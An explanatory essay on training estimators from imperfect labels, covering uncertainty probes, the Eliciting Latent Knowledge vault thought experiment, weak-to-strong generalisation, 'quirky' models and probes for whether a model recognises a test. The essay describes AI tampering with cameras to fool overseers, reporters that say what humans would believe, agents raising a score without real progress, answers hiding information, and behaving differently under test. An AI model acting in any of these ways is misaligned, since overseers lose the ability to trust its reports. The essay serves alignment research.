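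The number of wrong labels depends on how close the true entropy is to the threshold. A model that chooses evenly between two meanings can never give a reading above 0.69, so it is always labelled "low", just like a model that always gives the same answer. If the hidden states identified both cases perfectly, the probe would give both a zero probability of high entropy.

In practice the hidden states are less informative than that, so the probe's probability usually rises gradually with the entropy, and Kossen and colleagues point out that it can serve as a finer score. They also tried training on graded labels, which did not improve early results. Using binary labels probably loses little if the score is only used to rank questions. But a score of 0.8 means that a ten-answer test would probably give an entropy above the threshold, not that the answer has an 80% chance of being wrong or that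 the entropy is 0.8 nats.

### Variation and truth

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary. If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia all ten times it is asked, its semantic entropy is 0 and a perfect probe would rate the answer as certain. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can rate a false answer as certain when the model has learned it as true.

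The score can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. A model asked for a prime number below 20 could give any of eight correct answers. If it gave each with equal probability, its semantic entropy would be 2.08 nats.

Both cases are systematic errors if the target quantity is the chance that the answer is wrong, but not if it is variation. A probe trained on semantic entropy learns these errors, and more samples and better grouping would not remove them. A developer who wants to estimate correctness needs answers from a source other than the model, at least for testing. Those reference answers can also be imperfect. Kossen and colleagues scored short answers by their word overlap with the reference answer and used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to judge longer ones.

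### Semantic Self-Distillation

A semantic entropy probe gives one number per question. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator to predict the whole distribution of answers. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which places similar answers close together. The estimator, a small neural network, takes a single hidden state from the last token of the question and predicts the distribution of these vectors as a mixture of Gaussians.

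If q(z) is the predicted density at position z, the uncertainty score is

−ln ∫ q(z)² dz.

The score is low when the predicted answers lie close together and high when they are spread out. For a mixture of Gaussians this integral has an exact formula, so the estimator needs no sampling.

Phillips and colleagues tested seven language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which contains factual questions, and MMLU, which includes more reasoning. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones.

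| Method | Answers sampled in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of the sampled answers' vectors | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The new method's teacher is the spread of the sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the student had a higher AUROC than this teacher for four of the seven models. Most of the differences were small, but for one Llama model the student's AUROC was 0.737 and the teacher's was 0.666. On MMLU, the student did better for only one model.

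A student could do better than its teacher because it averages out the sampling error, as the motor's estimator does. Phillips and colleagues suggest another reason. When the model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the teacher's reading is zero, but the student may still give the question a high score because it resembles questions with varied answers. That score is a less accurate estimate of variation but a better indication that the answer is wrong. The student would not help with a falsehood that the model repeats on a question that looks easy.

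The predicted distribution also gives a likelihood for any answer. This likelihood separated the model's own answers from answers to different questions very well (AUROC 0.90 to 0.99), but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC 0.52 to 0.62). A plausible wrong answer lies close to the other answers the model might give, so the likelihood indicates whether an answer fits the question but is little help in judging whether it is true.

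The correctness probe did better than the entropy probe on both datasets and slightly better than semantic entropy itself on MMLU, but its training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. A developer who has reference answers for the topics users ask about should probably train a probe on correctness. The entropy probe is more useful when there are no reference answers or the topics are hard to predict.

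### A teacher that needs the labels

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, trained a detector to find the first wrong step in a long chain of reasoning, which a single score for the whole chain does not show. They treat the hidden states of successive steps as a path and look for the point where this path departs from that of correct reasoning.

The teacher model needs labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, even when it scores new reasoning. It averages the hidden states of the correct steps and measures every step relative to that average. It then keeps the directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps. It calculates how far and how abruptly the hidden states move along those directions, and converts the result into a probability of error. The student is a recurrent network that takes only the hidden states as input and is trained on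 the step labels and the teacher's probabilities.

On familiar data, both models did better than detectors based on entropy, probes or attention. On other datasets and language models, the teacher remained accurate, but the student's accuracy fell sharply. Alvarez and Baheri call the teacher an upper bound on what the hidden states can reveal, not a usable detector.

The teacher's accuracy may be too optimistic even as an upper bound. If a chain contains only one correct step, the average of its correct steps is that step, so its distance from the average is zero and the error is easy to identify. With more correct steps the advantage shrinks, but each still pulls the average towards itself. Part of the teacher's stable accuracy may therefore come from the labels. The student has to infer that information from hidden states, and what it learns on one dataset may not apply to another.

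The method also depends on errors changing the hidden states. Alvarez and Baheri prove that it finds the first error with high probability if that step moves the path of hidden states far enough from correct reasoning. They note that no detector based on the path is guaranteed to find the error if the hidden states at the wrong step look like those at a correct one.

### Probes for reasoning failures

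In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) compared several probes with methods that use no hidden states. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For attempts that ended in a wrong answer, they restarted the model from many intermediate steps, usually 8 or 16 times per step, and counted how often it reached the right answer.

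These restarts, which are the compute-heavy test, divide failed attempts into three kinds. In the first, the model rarely succeeds even when restarted from the beginning. In the second, called a near miss, the model could still have succeeded from every step tested. In the third, the model's chance of success falls to 10% or less partway through and stays there. The step where it falls is called the fatal step.

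One probe, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both language models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other. Before evaluating the probes, the researchers had decided that a probe had to beat the best such baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this one did not.

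The probe also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. With the larger model, it gave 81% of the attempts with a fatal step at least a 0.5 probability of being right, compared with 47% of the near misses. Another probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on the restarts' success rates, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The probes differed in several other ways, so the study does not show that the difference in labels caused the reversal.

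Some of the stored labels were wrong. For example, the grading software rejected correct answers that said "true" instead of "yes" and marked as wrong any answer it could not read. Correcting the known yes/no and true/false errors changed the main results only slightly. But these errors depend on the form of the question, so a model can learn to predict them.

Another experiment gives some evidence of this. It separated problems the model could not solve from those where it made a fatal step. After the researchers removed problems with suspect grading, the best baseline's AUROC for the larger model fell from 0.666 to 0.617, while that of a classifier reading the network's internal activity fell only from 0.721 to 0.700. The baseline may have been predicting some of the grader's mistakes from the question. Subhnil and colleagues point out that the removed problems may also have been easier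 to recognise.

### Probes against a length rule

Subhnil and colleagues compared how well the probes locate the fatal step with how well a rule does using only the number of steps in the attempt. The rule always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the length, which the researchers fitted on other problems. It works fairly well because fatal steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

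With the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.9% of attempts. A probe trained directly to find that step did so in 46.3% on average and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes improved slightly on the rule with one version of the training procedure, but not clearly with the other.

Of two further probes, one learned from the restarts' success rates and the other from final answers. The researchers ran each with two sets of inputs and five random starting points, and all 20 runs scored below the length rule. About two thirds of the test attempts were also in the success-rate probe's training data, which should have helped it. On problems kept out of that probe's training, both probes still scored below the rule in every run.

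The hidden states may still contain information about the fatal step, because the restarts used to label it are noisy. If the model has a 20% chance of success from some step, eight independent restarts will all fail 17% of the time. Two sets of restarts disagreed about the kind of failure in 84 of 815 shared attempts, so even a perfect detector would not have matched all the labels. For about half of the attempts, the researchers had also stored a hidden state from an earlier step instead of the final one. But the length rule was tested against the same noisy labels, so noise alone does not explain why a method with so much more information did no better.

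Without the length rule for comparison, the probe's score of 46.3% might have looked like evidence that it could find the fatal step. Probes for semantic entropy need the same kind of comparison. On the biomedical questions, Kossen and colleagues' probe for the smaller Llama model did very well even at early layers. They attributed this to yes/no questions, which allow few answers and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can score well there by recognising the form of the question. None of their baselines used the question's text alone, so it is unclear how much of the probes' accuracy on the other datasets has a similar explanation.

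A developer can test for this by training a simple classifier on the question's length, form and topic, using the same labels and held-out questions as the probe. If the classifier does as well, it is the better choice, because it needs less computation and works with models whose hidden states are not available. If the probe does better, the developer should also compare the two on questions of the same form, because a probe that only separates yes/no questions from open ones does not help identify which yes/no answers to doubt.

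## Estimating what a model knows when no trusted measurement exists

Developers can repeat a semantic entropy test at any time, but there is no comparable test for what a model knows. People can check some of a model's answers, but an estimator would be most useful for the answers nobody can check. For those, the teacher sensor has to be human judgement, another model's judgement or the model's own statements, each of which can be wrong in ways that depend on the question.

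### A vault watched by a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the vault through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so the AI controls it.

The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video this second model scores highly. The search may find a plan that keeps the diamond safe, or it may find one with the same score that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

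The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge but do not define it formally. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably follows the fact in question, which makes the model's predictions more accurate.

The developers therefore consider adding a reporter, a model that produces answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. The reporter is a learned estimator whose target quantity is the true answer and whose input signals are the predictor's internal state. Its teacher sensor is a human labeler who watches the video and answers the same question. Human labelers label only scenes simple enough for them to be confident, and the developers hope that the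 reporter will also be right about complicated ones.

### Two reporters with the same training error

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's internal state. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the direct translator checks whether the diamond is at any position inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude.

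Suppose people label 10,000 scenes correctly. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same training error, and more labels of this kind would not distinguish them. They differ only when the diamond is gone and nobody could tell from the video, in which case the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

If labellers are sometimes fooled during training, their labels favour the wrong reporter. Suppose they miss tampering in 100 of the 10,000 scenes. The human simulator still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900.

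The problem can be written in the same way as a sensor's systematic error. Let T be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it is not, and let S be the person's answer. Then

S = T + b,

where b is 0 in ordinary scenes and 1 when the diamond is gone but looks safe. With enough labels from all kinds of scenes, the reporter would learn E[T | X] + E[b | X], where X is the predictor's internal state. X contains the tampering, so the reporter could predict b exactly, just as the motor's vibration signal revealed when the connector would fail. Restricting the labels to scenes where b is 0 removes the error from the training data. But then the data no longer determines whether the reporter learns T or T + b.

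### Better training data

One way to tell the reporters apart is to collect labels for scenes that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the scene truthfully. A reporter that imitates an observer would get these scenes wrong.

Christiano and colleagues reply with a more thorough human simulator. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. An observer may overlook the one the operator used, but a reporter could check all 100. The reporter would match every label the operator gave, yet it would still fail when the AI used a weakness that no person understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

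AI assistants might help people understand enough to label those scenes too. This could fail because explaining something can take far more computation than predicting it. For example, a network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone could train a system to explain why they fold that way. People could also try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but it might not contain anything they would recognise as a diamond.

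### More sensors

The developers could install a second set of cameras and microphones that the predictor is not trained to predict, and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. The labellers would then notice some tampering that the first set missed. But a human simulator can adapt by estimating what all the sensors will show and answering what a person would conclude from them. If the AI can find the new sensors or guess where they are, this need not take much more computation than before.

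The developers could also train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then ask it about hundreds of sensors that they never installed. But every sensor described in training exists, so the model is never trained to predict what a missing sensor would have shown. If it can detect that a sensor is missing, its output could be meaningless. Even a correct prediction might not help, because if the AI tampers with every sensor it finds, the correct prediction for a camera that was never installed is the false picture the AI would have made it show.

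These objections do not apply to the motor, which cannot interfere with a thermocouple. A second sensor helps with the motor because its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In the vault, the AI's search favours plans that make the readings look good, so the search can produce errors that all the sensors share.

### Penalties on reporters

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might still do so by adding a penalty, based on how the reporters work, that the human simulator incurs and the direct translator avoids. Christiano and colleagues discuss the first five penalties in the table. The last two come from a competition for new proposals that drew 197 entries and awarded $274,000, as described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

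| Penalise reporters that... | Why this might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Are complex | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's model of the world is very detailed, translating it may be more complex still |
| Compute for a long time | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training questions may be easy to answer by simulating a person |
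| Use late steps of the predictor's computation | The theft comes before the video that hides it | What people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
| Work with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the predicted video | A reporter can check for the right predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Give inconsistent answers to similar scenes | People may spot the tampering in one scene and miss it in another | A reporter can choose answers that look consistent |
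| Change their answers abruptly | A slightly faster trick can suddenly become invisible to people | The predictor's own state may change abruptly, as a sentence does when someone inserts "not" |
| Give answers that are of little use to another AI | True answers contain useful information | A reporter can hide information in answers to questions that people cannot settle |

The penalty on late steps shows how such a counterexample works. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still steal it. A reporter that has to use early steps can save computation by answering "safe" at that point.

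### Worst cases and ordinary practice

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any possible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a method that works for today's systems could fail with little warning soon after systems surpass people. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, not that it will usually fail. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case.

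Several of the counterexamples matter mainly for this standard, because they require a predictor whose concepts have no simple relation to ours, or a reporter that recognises its own predictor. The Alignment Research Center describes the more elaborate ways of hiding information in answers as an additional pessimistic assumption. The objection to extra sensors also depends on the AI being able to defeat all of them. If it can't, a second camera is a good idea. Christiano and colleagues agree that installing many independent sensors seems sensible, but they don't want to depend on them.

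The tie between the two reporters is a common problem that arises whenever people can label only the easy cases but the estimator has to work on hard ones. Labellers' mistakes are also common, and they favour the human simulator from the start. The argument does not establish which reporter training tends to find. Researchers can test this only on questions whose answers they know, so they experiment on models that are weaker than they are or that they have deliberately trained to give wrong answers.

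### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human teacher with a small language model. At OpenAI, they first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

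(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the student trained on correct labels 80%, the share is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a share of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. When predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last result is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

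Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or made results worse, when the teacher and student were close in size.

A student trained on wrong labels can be right partly because random errors average out. But many of a weak model's mistakes are systematic, since it tends to get the same kinds of question wrong, and a large model that reads the question could learn to predict these mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that unlimited training data should therefore lead to perfect imitation and a share of zero.

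The researchers found some imitation, since the students often agreed with their teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student repeats the teacher's mistakes in at least 10% of cases. Stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers identified using correct labels, raised the share recovered on the language questions by 15 percentage points. The method therefore depends on stopping in time, as it does with memorised noise. Larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and early experiments suggested that students did better when the teacher's mistakes were hard to imitate.

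These results are reliable for the tasks tested because the researchers checked them against correct labels and did not use GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks while developing their methods. It is less clear whether the results apply to human teachers. Large language models learn from human writing, so they may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. The training text also contains many correct answers to questions like those in the tests, which could make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. On many of the tasks examined more closely, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them.

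### Newer weak-to-strong results

Later work found conditions in which the student no longer outperforms its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers whose weak teacher labeled images unlike those it was trained on. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. A person judging an unfamiliar kind of AI output is in a similar position to that teacher, so this failure may be more relevant than the earlier successes.

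The gap between teacher and student also matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models to give better answers, and a student with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a teacher of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. For a given gap, larger students tended to improve more. These models are all small, and the comparison does not cover a human teacher whose student knows far more.

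*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues working with Anthropic, reports the highest figure. Their teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and their student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which found a method that recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

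The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that returned the share recovered. They therefore chose their methods with the help of correct answers, which a developer would not have for questions that nobody can answer. The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning what the student knew. In the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.

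Wen and colleagues found that the best method also did well on mathematics and programming after some tuning, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they didn't find a good way to bring out the larger model's own judgement. The 97% result still comes from only two small models.

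### Models trained to give wrong answers

Weak-to-strong experiments measure a student model's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a probe can read the right answer from a model's hidden states while the model gives a wrong one. They trained language models to answer yes/no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In Bob's addition, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, so 34 + 25 = 69 counts as true and 34 + 25 = 59 as false. In Bob's geography, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

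The researchers made 96 "quirky" models by combining 12 sets of questions with eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the true answer and the model's answer are usually the same, so a probe could learn either one, much as a reporter could learn what is true or what a person would conclude. Testing the probes on prompts with Bob then showed which they had learned.

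In the middle layers, the probes' outputs mostly matched the truth. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's answers and Alice's. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on Alice's. The table shows this test's results for some of the methods.

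| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, including Bob's | 15% |

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, using contrast pairs. Each pair consists of the same question followed by each of two possible answers, and the probe receives the hidden states for both. The method looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two answers add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5. These conditions don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used labels to settle that. Adding hard questions that people can't label made the method much worse, even though it can use them without labels.

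Probes on later layers were less reliable because they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar questions, they would use the first layer that reached 0.88. A developer can apply this rule without labels for the untrustworthy cases.

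The same hidden states can also be used to flag unusual cases. The researchers recorded the outputs of probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases lay from that pattern, using the same kind of distance as the turbine trust score. With the best probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Part of that separation could come from the name in the prompt, but the method worked less well on the three sets of questions where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it also detected a difference in how the model answered.

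The researchers knew the right answers, so these experiments have an exact reference measurement. They are good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while its hidden states still contain the right one. They are weaker evidence about the human simulator, because Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, the models learned them in a short final round of training, and a single word switches them on. A more capable model might also have a detailed representation of what a person would believe, and the experiments did not test whether the probes could distinguish that from the truth.

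EleutherAI, to which two of the four researchers belonged, also tried to improve on these probes. Its new method required a probe to give similar scores to different wordings of the same statement, and could combine this with labels. Averaged over all layers, the best version had an AUROC of 0.648 in the test with Bob's hard questions, while a simple probe that compares the average hidden states of true and false statements reached 0.63. EleutherAI called the project largely unsuccessful. Requiring consistent scores under negation and rewording could not rule out a human simulator even if it worked perfectly, because a consistent person's false beliefs meet that requirement as well as true statements do.

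### Probes trained on another model's verdicts

Developers often have another model label the training data because this is faster and cheaper than asking people. As with a faulty sensor, the probe then learns any labeling mistakes it can predict from the hidden states.

One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found uses such a probe to choose training data. The weak model labels each pair of chatbot answers, and a logistic regression learns to predict these labels from the strong model's hidden states. The method ranks the examples on four criteria, including whether the probe predicts an example's label correctly when that example is kept out of its training, and whether the example's neighbours have the same label. It then trains the strong model on the top half. This recovered 75% of the gap, measured against people's preferences.

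Selecting predictable labels removes random mistakes but may keep systematic ones. Suppose the weak model mislabels 10% of examples at random and another 10% because it always prefers the longer answer. The method discards many of the random mistakes because the probe cannot predict them, but the other mistakes look trustworthy because the probe can predict them from the answers' length. The 75% suggests that this was not a severe problem with these data, but the score combined four criteria, so the result does not show how much the probe contributed.

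Another of the agents' methods relies less on the weak model. It uses contrast-consistent search to fit a probe to the strong model's hidden states, then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the probe's scale means "better". For that decision, the weak model only has to be right more often than wrong. The method then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak label agree, and trains the strong model further to give consistent answers when the two options swap places. It recovered 93% of the gap, which should be read with the same caution as the 97% because the agents had the scoring service to guide them.

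A developer who trains a probe on a model's verdicts can check a random sample by hand. If people disagree with 8% of the verdicts overall but with 30% of those on medical questions, the probe has probably learned the medical errors. This check works only for questions people can answer. For the rest, the probe may agree with fresh verdicts from the same model because both contain the same errors, just as the motor's estimates may agree with new readings from a faulty sensor.

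### The model's own statements

Asking the model is easier than training a probe, but its statements may not match what it has learned. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo, so they knew exactly what the model was withholding. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it.

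The researchers then tried to recover the word, using only the model's outputs in some methods and its hidden states in others. One hidden-state method treated a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and checked which word it made most likely. Both approaches worked. Hidden states can therefore reveal information that a model does not output explicitly, but they may not be needed, at least for a single word. Confirming a model's estimate of whether a plan is safe is also harder than confirming a guess at a secret word.

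*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the first one leaves out. The second persona can use the model's internal states directly, so it needs no separate probe, but it still has to learn from examples of good reports. If people can confirm only the easy reports, a truthful persona and one that reports whatever people would accept can fit the examples equally well.

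### Recognising a test

Developers may also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because its behaviour in tests would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. They know which prompts come from tests and can train a probe on those labels, but the probe estimates whether a prompt is a test, not whether the model has recognised it as one.

Suppose 90% of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% of ordinary prompts. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only the format classifies 92.5% correctly, even if the model doesn't use the difference. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier, as with uncertainty probes, would reveal this.

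The model's written reasoning is another source of labels. A second model could read it and mark every case where the first one mentions a test. These labels omit cases where the model recognizes a test but does not write that down, so the probe's probabilities will be too low, as with the technician who missed faults. If the model mentions tests mostly in mathematics problems, the probe may also learn to treat mathematics as a sign that the model recognizes a test.

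Developers can check more directly by presenting the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing what the model does. If it refuses 30% of the requests that look like tests and 10% of those that look like ordinary use, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, whatever the probe's score. If the probe's score also predicts which requests the model treats differently, on prompts kept out of the probe's training, that is some evidence that the probe measures whether the model recognises a test and not just the prompt's format.
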